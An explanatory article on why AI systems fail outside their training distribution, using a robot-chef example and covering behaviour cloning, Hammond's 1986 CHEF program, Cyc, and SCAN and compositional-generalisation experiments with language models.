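# How AI systems fail, and sometimes cope, when asked to do something they were not trained for

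## What brittleness is, shown by a robot chef with an unknown dish

In artificial intelligence, brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when a task or situation differs from those that engineers built or trained a system for. A brittle system may do excellent work right up to that limit, and it is hard to tell from its good results where the limit is. Designers of rule-based programs struggled with brittleness in the 1980s, and it has persisted through several changes of technology since.

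Suppose engineers train a robot chef on fifty dishes. Human cooks steer its arms through each dish many times, until it can make tomato pasta, omelettes and poached eggs on toast without help. Then a customer orders shakshuka (eggs poached in a spiced tomato sauce), which is not one of the fifty.

The robot might cook the most similar dish it knows and serve tomato pasta, or it might stall. It might carry on at full speed and make a mess, for example by beating the eggs into the sauce as it would for an omelette. It might ask the customer what shakshuka is. Or it might make the pasta sauce, press hollows into it and crack an egg into each, which is roughly what a decent human cook would do after hearing the dish described. If the robot makes the wrong dish or a mess, someone watching from across the room would think it was cooking competently until the plate arrived.

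In 2024 Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* described restaurant robots from Shanghai to New York that make burgers, dosas and stir-fries by repeating the same steps in the same way. Ishika Singh, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, wanted a robot that could search the fridge and cupboards and make dinner from what it found. She traced the difficulty to the usual way of programming robots, in which roboticists write down every action along with its preconditions and effects. A robot programmed this way can't respond to an event nobody wrote down, such as butter falling on the floor and needing a substitute. If a robot learns from examples instead, nobody has to foresee every event, but the robot is limited by the range of those examples.

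### The training distribution and what lies outside it

A system's training distribution is the range of situations, requests and answers its training examples came from, together with how often each occurred. For the chef, this means fifty dishes, one kitchen, the habits of the cooks who gave the lessons and, say, omelettes coming up ten times as often as soups. Frequencies matter because a system can do badly on things that were rare in its training. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses the term label shift for a change in how often each answer is the right one while everything else stays the same. A cold week in which half the customers want soup would be an example.

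A request is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training examples in a way that matters to the task. Requests can be out-of-distribution to different degrees and in different ways. For a robot chef, an order for shakshuka counts if the chef was never trained to make it, while having to serve a familiar dish on a chipped plate hardly does.

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were not in the training data. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the main mathematical theories assume new data will resemble the old. One of them analyses when a model trained on a random sample will probably make few errors on further examples from the same source, such as another omelette for a robot chef trained on omelettes. For out-of-distribution cases, such as that robot's first shakshuka, the theory offers very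 little, and no guarantees exist in general.

Testing under familiar conditions does not close this gap. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) studied software agents that coordinate a simulated response to fires. An agent trained on fires starting at one fixed place scored well when the test fires started there too, but that score was a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere. Coordinators trained in ordinary weather did worse in hotter, drier and windier conditions, yet they still outperformed the simpler methods in the comparison, so a brittle system can be the best one available.

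*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) uses "brittleness" more narrowly, for failures after tiny changes, such as a single altered pixel that makes a network misclassify an image. The chef's trouble with shakshuka is brittleness in the broader sense.

### How a robot learns from demonstrations

The chef got its fifty dishes by behaviour cloning, the simplest way of learning from demonstrations. Each training example records what the robot's cameras and other sensors registered, the instruction, and the movement that the human cook made at that moment. Training then adjusts a policy, the learned rule that turns what a robot observes and is told into its next movements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, give the quantity that training tries to make small:

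$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,g,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $h$ is the history of observations, $g$ is the robot's task, and $a$ is the cook's action. The policy has adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, g)$ is the probability it assigns to that action. If that probability is 0.2, the example adds about 1.6 to the average; if it is 0.9, the example adds about 0.1. Training lowers this average, so it raises the probability of the cook's action given the observations and the task.

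The average runs over the demonstrations and nothing else. Two policies could have exactly the same score on the fifty dishes and do quite different things with shakshuka, and the formula would give no reason to prefer either. What happens there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. The extrapolation may be good. But the probabilities of all possible movements add up to one whatever the input, so the policy always has some movement to offer, and a question to the customer can only come out if the designers made asking one of the available actions. This is why a fluent mess is such a natural outcome. (A stall is possible too, when the likeliest movement is to stay where it is.)

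A second weakness comes from the robot's own mistakes. Demonstrations cover the situations skilled cooks get into but, as Gao and colleagues explain, not the ones a learner's errors lead to. If the chef sets the pan down slightly off-centre, the next camera image differs a little from anything in the demonstrations, and the next movement is a little worse. Imitating single actions closely therefore does not guarantee a finished dish. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem covariate shift and lists it among the primary obstacles to trustworthy use of policies learned from demonstrations. An unknown dish makes it worse because the robot starts outside the demonstrated situations, before it has made any mistake.

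A policy can also fail by averaging different demonstrations. If some demonstrators pick up a cup by the handle and others by the rim, the robot may reach for a point where there is nothing to hold. The *Physical AI* survey covers several methods that keep the alternatives separate, but none of them determines which alternative suits a dish the robot has never made.

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, count a model as a VLA only if it generates the control commands directly, which excludes systems in which a language model picks "crack egg" from a menu of ready-made skills. VLAs now usually start from a model already trained on large amounts of text and images from the internet,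 including plenty of shakshuka recipes, but those recipes are not enough to teach a robot to cook. Brumfiel (2025), in *ChatGPT can help write an essay*, likewise told radio listeners that AI could find a recipe but could not cook anyone dinner. The model has to learn from robot demonstrations how to turn the words into arm movements.

### Another kitchen, another dish, another technique

A task can be new to the chef in three ways, and each requires something different. The first is new surroundings, such as making a plain omelette in another kitchen, where the pans hang on the wall and the counter is higher. The second is a new combination of known skills. Shakshuka requires simmering a sauce, cracking eggs and poaching them. The fifty dishes include all of these steps, but the chef has never practised them in this order. Researchers call success at this compositional generalisation. The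 third is a new skill or aim. Hand-pulled noodles require stretching dough into strands, which none of the fifty dishes involves, so the chef cannot make them by rearranging old movements. Making a familiar curry for a guest who cannot chew would be a new aim.

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), a different team from the survey's, classify changes to robot arm tasks more finely in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. They start from a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and change one thing at a time. They count a change as visual if the first camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. One change can be all three. By this test, "another kitchen" covers two different problems, since a sink of another colour changes only the picture while a higher counter also changes the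 movement.

The team tested three VLAs on four base tasks and 55 altered versions of them, in 885 trials. The models struggled with most kinds of change. They coped better with purely visual changes than with changes that required new behaviour, except when the camera moved. The taxonomy covers single changes to short tasks, so the trials measured nothing close to cooking a new dish, which takes dozens of steps.

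### Common sense and the five steps of fallback reasoning

To manage shakshuka, the chef would need what *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021), which predates the current robots, calls common sense. Brachman and Levesque define it as "the ability to make effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" for ordinary, practical goals. They argue that AI has mostly pursued expertise instead. Its big successes came in narrow fields such as the game of Go, face recognition and the diagnosis of infectious disease, and when a problem falls just outside a system's expertise, the system has no common sense to fall back on. They apply this criticism equally to the expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on rules taken from specialists, and to systems trained on large amounts of data.

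One response was to write down the obvious facts that such systems lacked, such as that people who die stay dead. The Cyc project has collected millions of them. Brachman and Levesque value that work but think it misses the main thing, which is using the right fact at the right moment to pursue a goal. In their account, most human activity is routine, and when something odd interrupts it, people first use common sense to quickly find a plausible explanation or a next action. They turn to slower analysis only if that fails.

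How it finds the plausible explanation is less clear. In a review of the two authors' book *Machines Like Us*, the computer scientist Kautz (2023) admires the book's examples, such as a driver at a traffic light stuck on red, but doubts its algorithms. If the chef's sauce will not simmer, the hob may be off, the gas may have run out, or the pan may be on the wrong ring, and there are always other possible causes. Kautz argues that a reasoner without probabilities would need an astronomical number of tie-breaking rules, one for every pair of rival explanations in every circumstance.

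*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) collects evidence that human expertise is brittle too. In one study, surgeons' years of practice did not predict how well they did on a virtual-reality simulator of keyhole surgery; only previous experience with that simulator did. In another, stronger bridge players found it harder to adapt to arbitrary rule changes. A human chef's first shakshuka may well be poor, so the fair comparison is between the robot and a person whose expertise no longer applies.

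We can split that fallback reasoning into five steps to compare machines, though in a real cook the steps overlap and repeat.

1. Notice the unfamiliarity. The chef registers that no dish among the fifty matches the order. Engineers can build a version of this: *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* describes a score for how typical a new example is of the training data, and a low score can trigger a warning. The hard part is scoring the right thing. Eggs, tomatoes and a pan make a perfectly typical picture, and only the word "shakshuka" is new.

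2. Retrieve something similar. Pasta sauce and poached eggs are the useful memories. Tomato soup resembles shakshuka more closely in colour, but it is too thin to hold an egg in place, so the likeness has to be one that matters to the result.

3. Plan from the purpose of the task. The customer should get firm whites and soft yolks in a thick, hot sauce. The sauce needs longer than the eggs, so it goes first. The eggs will sit in hollows with their tops exposed, whereas in the old poaching recipe water surrounded them, so the pan needs a lid to trap steam. Neither of the two old recipes contains that lid.

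4. Try and check. The chef presses a spoon into the sauce and watches whether the hollow holds. If it fills up, the sauce needs more time. A few minutes after the eggs go in, a gentle shake of the pan shows whether the whites have set. Carrying out the movements is no proof of the outcome. The *Physical AI* survey makes this point with a robot that washes a cup: every motion may succeed, and whether the cup is clean still needs its own observation.

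5. Ask or decline. Some questions have no answer in the kitchen, such as whether the customer minds a runny yolk. If there are no eggs, the chef should report that. Faced with an order for hand-pulled noodles, it would do best to refuse.

The outcomes described at the start differ in what the robot failed to do. The robot that serves tomato pasta retrieves a familiar dish without detecting that the order is new. One possible cause is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not outside it. For example, if tomatoes on the counter always meant pasta during training, the policy never had to use the words of the order. The robot that makes a mess follows a plan without checking it. The robot that stalls may have detected that the dish was new but had no next step.

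### Where the missing steps might come from

Many roboticists expect broader data and larger models to supply them. Kawaharazuka and colleagues write that the hope behind VLAs is that large-scale joint training on vision, language and action will let robots take on new tasks with little or no extra data for each. Chelsea Finn of Stanford University, whose work Brumfiel reported, believes AI may be about to power a new era in robotics.

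The taxonomy team's trials partly support this view. Gao and colleagues compared a VLA trained on one robot dataset with a version trained on a much larger mixture of data from many kinds of robot. On changes that affect both the picture and the movement, average success was 22% for the first and 48% for the second. The second version was not significantly better where the first had been weakest, including on moved cameras and objects of altered shape. With a larger language model inside the VLA, success on changed instructions rose from 18% to 35%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test covered so few conditions that this result is about as consistent with a real benefit as with none, and both language models were small by 2026 standards.

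Others think AI systems need a different design. Brachman and Levesque want an architecture that decides when to break out of routine, which memories to consult and when to give up on an approach. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* argues that systems fail because they rely on people to retrain them instead of adapting themselves, so repairing failures one by one leaves the cause in place. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that present humanoid robots will not become dexterous despite the hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps billions, going into their training. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting for Fortune, quotes him calling the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". His objection is separate from the one about common sense, because even a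 robot with a flawless plan for shakshuka would need the dexterity to crack an egg.

Other researchers would design systems to hand over to people. Ilievski and colleagues favour teams of people and machines that cover each other's weaknesses, since people are better at working from a few examples and machines at handling data in bulk. They concede that in many domains such teams have so far done worse than the best person or the best model working alone. Handing over also takes human attention, so the robot has to choose when to ask. One method in the *Physical AI* survey, ThriftyDAgger, has a robot request help when several versions of its policy disagree about the next movement, or when its estimated chance of completing the task drops too low. Both triggers can fail if the estimates behind them are wrong. If every version of the chef's policy wrongly settles on tomato pasta, and the estimated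 chance of success stays high, the robot won't ask for help.

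## CHEF, a 1986 program that adapted recipes it knew

In 1986, CHEF already had several of these fallback steps built in. Kristian Hammond wrote the program for his doctorate at Yale. It made new recipes, mostly for Szechwan dishes, by changing recipes it had stored. CHEF worked only on symbols such as BEEF and STIR-FRY, and a separate simulator computed what each cooking step would do to the ingredients.

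In *Case-based Planning*, Hammond (1986) argues that planning is largely remembering. A surgeon preparing for an operation recalls a similar one and adjusts it rather than building a new one from elementary movements. Earlier planning programs made a separate plan for each goal, combined the plans and then dealt with any clashes. They kept no record of the clashes, so they ran into the same ones again. A case-based planner starts from a complete old plan and records what went wrong with it. CHEF began with ten recipes, including beef with green beans, broccoli with tofu, pork dumplings and a vanilla soufflé, and made 21 more from them.

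### Beef with broccoli, step by step

CHEF receives the request as three goals: make a stir-fry, include beef, and include broccoli. It first checks whether any such combination has caused a failure before. It has no failures on record yet, so it looks for the closest stored recipe.

CHEF finds a recipe for beef with green beans, which meets two of the goals exactly and the third, broccoli, in part, because Hammond had filed both green beans and broccoli under vegetables. The search gives most weight to the goals that are hardest to add later. Swapping a vegetable is easy, whereas turning a soufflé into a stir-fry means starting again. If several recipes match equally well, CHEF picks one at random.

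The program then replaces green beans with broccoli throughout the old recipe and applies any special instructions attached to the new ingredient, which Hammond calls critics. The broccoli critic adds a step to chop it into chunks before frying, and the chicken critic adds a step to remove the bones. In the resulting recipe, the cook marinates shredded beef, fries it for a minute, adds the broccoli and fries everything for three more minutes. CHEF also lists what should be true at the end, including that the beef is tender and the broccoli crisp.

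The simulator then applies hand-written rules to each step of the recipe in order. One rule is that meat gives off liquid in proportion to its weight when it fries, which comes to 4.8 teaspoons for half a pound of beef. Another is that a crisp vegetable becomes soggy after more than two minutes of stir-frying in a pan that contains liquid. The final table of results therefore includes soggy broccoli, but CHEF's list has crisp broccoli, so the program marks the recipe as a failure.

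The old recipe also fried its green beans for three minutes with the same amount of beef, and it passed the simulator. The sogginess rule applies only to vegetables described as crisp, so Hammond presumably hadn't described green beans that way, though many cooks would.

To find the cause, CHEF traces backwards through the simulator's record of which step produced which result. The search follows a fixed series of seven questions: what failed, what should have happened, which step should have achieved it, what condition spoiled that step, where the condition came from, whether the condition serves any goal, and whether the step that produced it does. Here, the liquid came from the frying beef and serves no goal, so a repair may get rid of it. But frying the beef makes it tender and gives the dish its savoury taste, so some version of that step has to stay.

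CHEF uses these answers to select one of twenty general descriptions of how plans fail. The one that fits here is a side effect that spoils a condition needed by something happening at the same time. It doesn't mention food, and Hammond meant such descriptions to work for any kind of planning. The program has 17 repair strategies, including reordering two steps, removing a side effect before it does harm, and splitting one step into several. Each description has a few of these strategies attached, and CHEF tries to turn each attached strategy into a cooking instruction. One calls for an action that would keep removing the liquid while the beef fries, but the program's library contains no such action, so CHEF can't use that strategy.

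In the repaired recipe the cook fries the broccoli alone for three minutes, takes it out of the pan, fries the beef for three minutes and returns the broccoli for the last half minute. The broccoli sits in the beef's juices during that half minute, which is too short to trigger the two-minute rule. CHEF runs every repaired recipe through the simulator again, and this one passes.

Finally, CHEF files the new recipe under the goals it meets and the problem it avoids, and links a warning to the features that caused the failure. Because CHEF traced the failure to meat juice and a crisp vegetable, the warning covers any stir-fry that combines meat with a crisp vegetable. When a user later asks for chicken with snow peas, the warning comes up before CHEF has chosen a recipe to adapt. CHEF then starts from the repaired beef with broccoli, although it has two chicken recipes stored. In the new recipe,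 the snow peas are cooked first and removed before the chicken goes in.

CHEF could learn this from one failed dish because it could explain what had caused the failure. Learning programs of the time that looked for features shared by many examples would have needed several soggy dishes, and might still have wrongly identified the garlic as the cause.

### What happened to the repairs in later dishes

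CHEF's first strawberry soufflé, made by adding fruit to the vanilla recipe, fell. The pulped strawberries had added 2.4 teaspoons of liquid and upset the balance between liquid and whipped egg. The program found four possible repairs: use strawberry preserves, drain the fruit, mix in more flour, or add egg white. It chose among them using rules of thumb such as "It is better to add more than to add new", and increased the egg whites from five to six.

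The warning CHEF stored covered liquid as well as fruit. When a user asked for a soufflé with kirsch, a cherry spirit, CHEF predicted the same collapse and started from the strawberry recipe. The relevant similarity was that both kirsch and strawberries make a batter wetter.

A stored repair could also cause trouble. Hammond describes a request for a chocolate soufflé when CHEF had only a strawberry soufflé recipe to adapt. The program kept the extra egg white that had offset the liquid from the strawberries. Cocoa adds no liquid, so the soufflé came out dry. The simulator detected the fault, and CHEF removed the extra egg white.

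Some dishes needed several rounds of fixes. For fish with peanuts, CHEF added salt to bring out the taste of the nuts, which also brought out an iodine taste in the fish. It added more rice wine to mask the iodine, but the extra liquid ruined the texture of the fish. It couldn't remove the wine, because its records showed that the wine was masking the iodine. So it replaced some of the wine with crushed ginger, which masks the taste without adding liquid.

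Sometimes no stored recipe avoided the problem CHEF predicted. For example, after duck made a batch of dumplings greasy, CHEF added a step to remove the fat before grinding the meat, and it stored that step for use with any duck dish. When it was later asked for duck with noodles, it had no noodle recipe that dealt with grease, so it took a pork noodle recipe and added the fat-removing step.

### Where the process stops

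All of this depended on material Hammond had written by hand: the categories of ingredients, the table of steps for adding each category to each type of dish, the simulator's rules and the terms for describing failures. CHEF could add recipes, warnings and critics to its memory, but it could not add repair strategies, and it did not learn new simulator rules from its failures.

Suppose nobody had entered okra into CHEF and a user asked for beef with okra. CHEF could still find a beef stir-fry, since two of the three goals would be familiar. But with no category for okra, it could not match okra to the green beans or look up how to add it, and the simulator would have no texture for okra to start from. CHEF would stop there, whereas a human cook would look at the okra and guess that it is some kind of vegetable.

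Someone could fix this by entering okra as a vegetable, and the program would then finish. In its table, the steps for adding a vegetable to a stir-fry are to clean it, chop it into chunks and fry it for three minutes. Chopped okra tends to turn slimy in a wet pan. If no rule covered slime, the simulator would report none, and CHEF would file the recipe as a success. This is worse for the user than a program that stops, because the bad recipe appears to have passed a test.

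An unfamiliar aim is harder still, because CHEF's goals concerned ingredients, tastes, textures and types of dish. A guest's nut allergy would fit none of these, so a dish with peanuts could pass every test. A person might ask whether anyone has an allergy. Hammond notes that CHEF had no way to have anyone else perform a task, and its repair strategies did not include asking, the last of the five fallback steps.

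Even in familiar cases, the simulator was a rough model of a kitchen. Under its rules, broccoli fried in beef juice stays crisp for exactly two minutes and goes soggy after that. CHEF explained failures using the same rules that the simulator had used to produce them, so, as Hammond points out, it could always explain what went wrong. A robot in a real kitchen could not count on this, because broccoli can go soggy for reasons that nobody has written down. Hammond acknowledged the limitation, writing that the recipes had at least passed "the test of a machine's hallucination of the world".

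He also intended the simulation to stand in for actual cooking, not to serve as forethought. CHEF's foresight came only from its stored warnings, so a robot running the program would have had to make soggy broccoli once before it could avoid making it again.

### Expert systems and Cyc

CHEF was a research demonstration, but expert systems built for practical use in the same years had a similar weakness. An expert system held hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from specialists such as doctors or geologists. Its makers called it brittle because it gave good advice only on cases its rules covered, and it usually could not detect when a case fell outside them.

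The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to illustrate this with a medical program and a rusty old car. The program asks its usual questions about the patient, the user truthfully reports the car's reddish spots, and the program diagnoses measles. None of its rules required the patient to be a living thing, because the doctors who supplied them had no reason to mention something that everyone they had taught already knew.

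Lenat's remedy was to write down what everyone already knows. He started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. He thought people cope with surprises by falling back on increasingly general knowledge and by drawing analogies with seemingly unrelated things. He and Edward Feigenbaum, one of the founders of expert systems, called this the breadth hypothesis. If it was right, no amount of extra medical knowledge would fix the medical program. It needed general facts, such as that measles infects people and that cars are not alive. Cyc's staff would enter such facts by hand in a logical language until the collection was large enough for the program to acquire much of the rest by reading. Expert systems could then use the collection when their own rules didn't cover a case.

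Lenat expected the project to take about a decade. It moved to a separate company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s, and he led it until his death in 2023. By then the staff had spent well over a thousand person-years on it. Cycorp found government and commercial customers, but Cyc did not become a common foundation for other AI systems, and it never reached the point of doing most of its learning by reading. In 2023 Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that language models needed explicit knowledge and step-by-step reasoning like Cyc's, because people can inspect each step from facts to conclusion and see where the reasoning goes wrong.

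The main criticism, from Brachman and Levesque, is that it is hard to find the right fact at the right moment. CHEF avoided this problem because it was small enough for its simulator to try every rule attached to frying each time a recipe fried something. A program with millions of statements can't try them all, so it needs a way to pick out the few that are relevant to okra in a wet pan. Adding statements broadens the collection but makes the relevant ones harder to find. It is also hard to say when such a collection would be complete enough. The car diagnosed with measles is easy to prevent once someone has thought of it, but the next absurd case may need a fact that nobody has entered.

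Present language models have much of the broad knowledge that Cyc's staff tried to enter by hand, at least about cooking. A good one, asked for beef with okra, will give a workable recipe and may well warn that okra can turn slimy. It learned this from text, without anyone having to enter okra as a vegetable. But a model can write a recipe without simulating the cooking and comparing the result with what the user wanted. It may do something similar if a user asks it to, or if engineers add a check. CHEF ran such a simulation for every recipe it made. It had no information about most foods, but it would not have accepted a dish that its rules predicted would be soggy.

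## Known words in new combinations: experiments with fully controlled training data

When a language model writes a workable recipe for beef with okra, it is hard to tell whether it worked the dish out from what it had learned about beef, okra and stir-frying, or whether its training text already contained recipes for beef with okra. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes this as a basic obstacle to testing large models. Their training sets are largely unknown, so a high score may come from combining known parts or from the combination having appeared in the training data.

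Some researchers avoid this problem by building a tiny artificial world and choosing every training example themselves. They can then hold back one combination and be certain that it is new to the network. The drawback is that these worlds are very different from ordinary life. They consist of commands to an imaginary walker, rows of coloured circles, or scrambled letters.

### Learning "jump" but not "jump twice"

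The best known of these worlds is SCAN. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained neural networks to turn short commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. SCAN has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 possible commands. "Jump" gives JUMP, "jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" gives LTURN JUMP.

In the command "jump around left after jump twice", the word "after" means that the second half is done first, so the answer begins JUMP JUMP. "Around left" means turning left and then doing the action, four times, which makes a full circle. The full answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. Someone who had learned "after", "twice" and "around left" from commands about walking and running, and had learned "jump" by itself, could get this right the first time.

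Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then write out the actions one by one. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best design got 99.8% right. One network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the others right.

Scores were much lower when the two researchers held back commands systematically. In one test, the networks saw "jump" only by itself during training, along with every kind of command for walking, running and looking. The best design scored 1.2% on commands that combined "jump" with other words. In another test, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. Giving it the correct length of each answer raised its score to 60.2%, so stopping too early explained only part of its errors.

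Networks that saw "turn left" only by itself did well, with a best score of 90.3%. This is because LTURN also occurs in the answers to "walk left" and "run left", so the networks saw that action in many settings, whereas JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". Lake and Baroni also compared the strings of numbers a network used to represent each command. "Run" was close to "look" and "walk", but "jump" was not close to any other command. The training had not led the network to treat it as another verb of movement. With eight combined "jump" commands in the training data, the network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

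Even the networks that did well made strange mistakes. One that had learned "turn left" as a standalone command could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". A person who understood the longer command would almost certainly understand the shorter one.

A reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so success on it might mean less than it seems. In their own paper, Lake and Baroni had suggested a remedy, which was to train a network on many small worlds with similar rules so that it would have to learn what the worlds had in common.

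### Practice on a stream of small languages

Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Ordinary training on SCAN uses one fixed language in which "jump" always means JUMP, so a network can score well by memorising what each word does in the contexts where it has appeared. The new method generates a different language for each training episode, with new word meanings and rules. Each episode contains 14 worked examples and 10 instructions to carry out. Because memorised meanings don't carry over between episodes, the network has to learn the meanings from the worked examples and apply them to the instructions.

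The network was a small transformer, the design behind current language models, with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, then tested both the network and 25 people recruited online on a language that was not in the network's training data.

In this language the answers are rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Blicket" alternates the colours on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what is on its left with what is on its right. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", the left side of "kiki" is green, red, green and the right side is blue, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

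People gave exactly the right answer in 80.7% of cases and the network in 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the worked examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network's scores come from sampling its answers at random according to their probabilities. When it always gave its most likely answer, the best of its training runs made no mistakes.

The two scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate people made them. The faultless run is therefore better evidence of what the network could do than the match with people. The network and the participants also didn't learn in comparable ways, since the participants needed only about 23 minutes on average but already had a lifetime of experience with language.

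The two researchers also applied the idea to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of its words during training. This cut the error rate on the "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the error rate was 100% on the length test and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a test in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni explain that the method works when a new task resembles the tasks practised in training, even if the particular instructions are new. Shuffling word meanings gives the network practice with new words but not with longer answers.

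### Chains of thought about scrambled letters

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, a process called chain-of-thought reasoning. If a model could handle each step separately, new combinations of steps should be easy. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested this by training models from scratch on strings of letters. The models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

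The experiments mainly used two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical task chains two operations, and the model writes the result of the first before the final answer.

The models got every written step and answer right on pairs of operations from the training data. Zhao and colleagues then trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice. Only 0.01% of the final answers were right. The model always got the intermediate step right, but then finished the task as if it were one of the similar pairs from its training.

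The reverse also happened. A model trained on the two operations in one order and tested on them in the opposite order wrote the wrong steps every time but gave the right answer every time. The answers were right because the two operations give the same result in either order. A user who checked only the answers would think the model had followed the instructions.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Small changes in the wording of the task, especially an inserted stray symbol, caused similar trouble.

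Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a mathematical limit on how badly a model can do:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the test tasks, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average error on the $n$ training examples, and $B$ is the largest possible error on one example. $\Delta$ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

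When $\Delta$ is 0, the formula gives the usual guarantee for new examples from the same source. But a pair of operations that never occurs in training has no overlap with the training data, so $\Delta$ is 1. The formula's upper limit on error is then at least $2B$, although no error can exceed $B$, so every model satisfies it, including one that solves every new pair. The case for a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

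Those experiments gave the models very little evidence that any operation may follow any other. Moving every letter 13 places twice restores the original text, and the other two training pairs use the same operations in opposite orders, which gives the same result. The three training pairs therefore produce only two distinct results, though a person would still manage the fourth pair.

The failure was also easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. When about 15 in every 100,000 of these examples showed the new operations, the models quickly learned to handle them. The team takes this as a sign of how much the models depend on having seen something similar, but it would also fit a model that already had most of the skill and lacked one piece.

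### Rewarding correct combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) got more encouraging results with a similar puzzle in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught 25 functions that alter a string of letters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a ready-made language model with 8 billion adjustable numbers. One function removes adjacent repeated letters and another adds the string's mirror image, so applying them in that order turns "hello" into "helo" and then "helooleh". The functions had names such as "func_16", which did not indicate what they do.

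The model first learned each function separately. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times without seeing a worked solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two groups, used combinations from one group for this training, and tested the model on combinations from the other. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate the model's own correct solutions to the same kind of problem.

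| Second stage of training | Right on chains of two functions | Right on chains of three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | close to 0% |
| Imitation of correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on single functions brought the model to about 90% on those, so its trouble with pairs did not come from ignorance of the parts. The models' mistakes on chains of three show what was missing. Without reinforcement learning on pairs, the models mostly ignored the chaining or misread its structure. With it, they stopped ignoring the chaining, and their commonest mistake was a slip inside one function. (Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the mistakes into types.)

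Some of this skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. A model that had learned Countdown's basic steps solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on combined string functions, but not on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model that had the same string training but had never learned Countdown's basic steps failed completely. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which uses the same string functions, traces the benefit to individual skills that reinforcement learning discovers and makes reusable.

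There is good evidence that the reinforcement learning added something to the model. If it only made the model quicker to produce answers it could already reach, as sceptics hold, the original model should catch up when given enough attempts. It did on easy problems, but on chains of five functions the gap widened from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with roughly a thousand. The trained model still failed most chains of three, scoring 27%.

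Other teams have had less success. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of problems in a finite number system. Even when the model could do the individual parts, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to chains of four string functions left accuracy below 3%. Training first on worked examples of combined functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

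These findings may be compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding successful attempts, and their model could already solve some pairs if it tried often enough. If a model almost never completes a chain of four, there is almost nothing to reward, so a developer would have to begin with short chains or provide a few worked examples.

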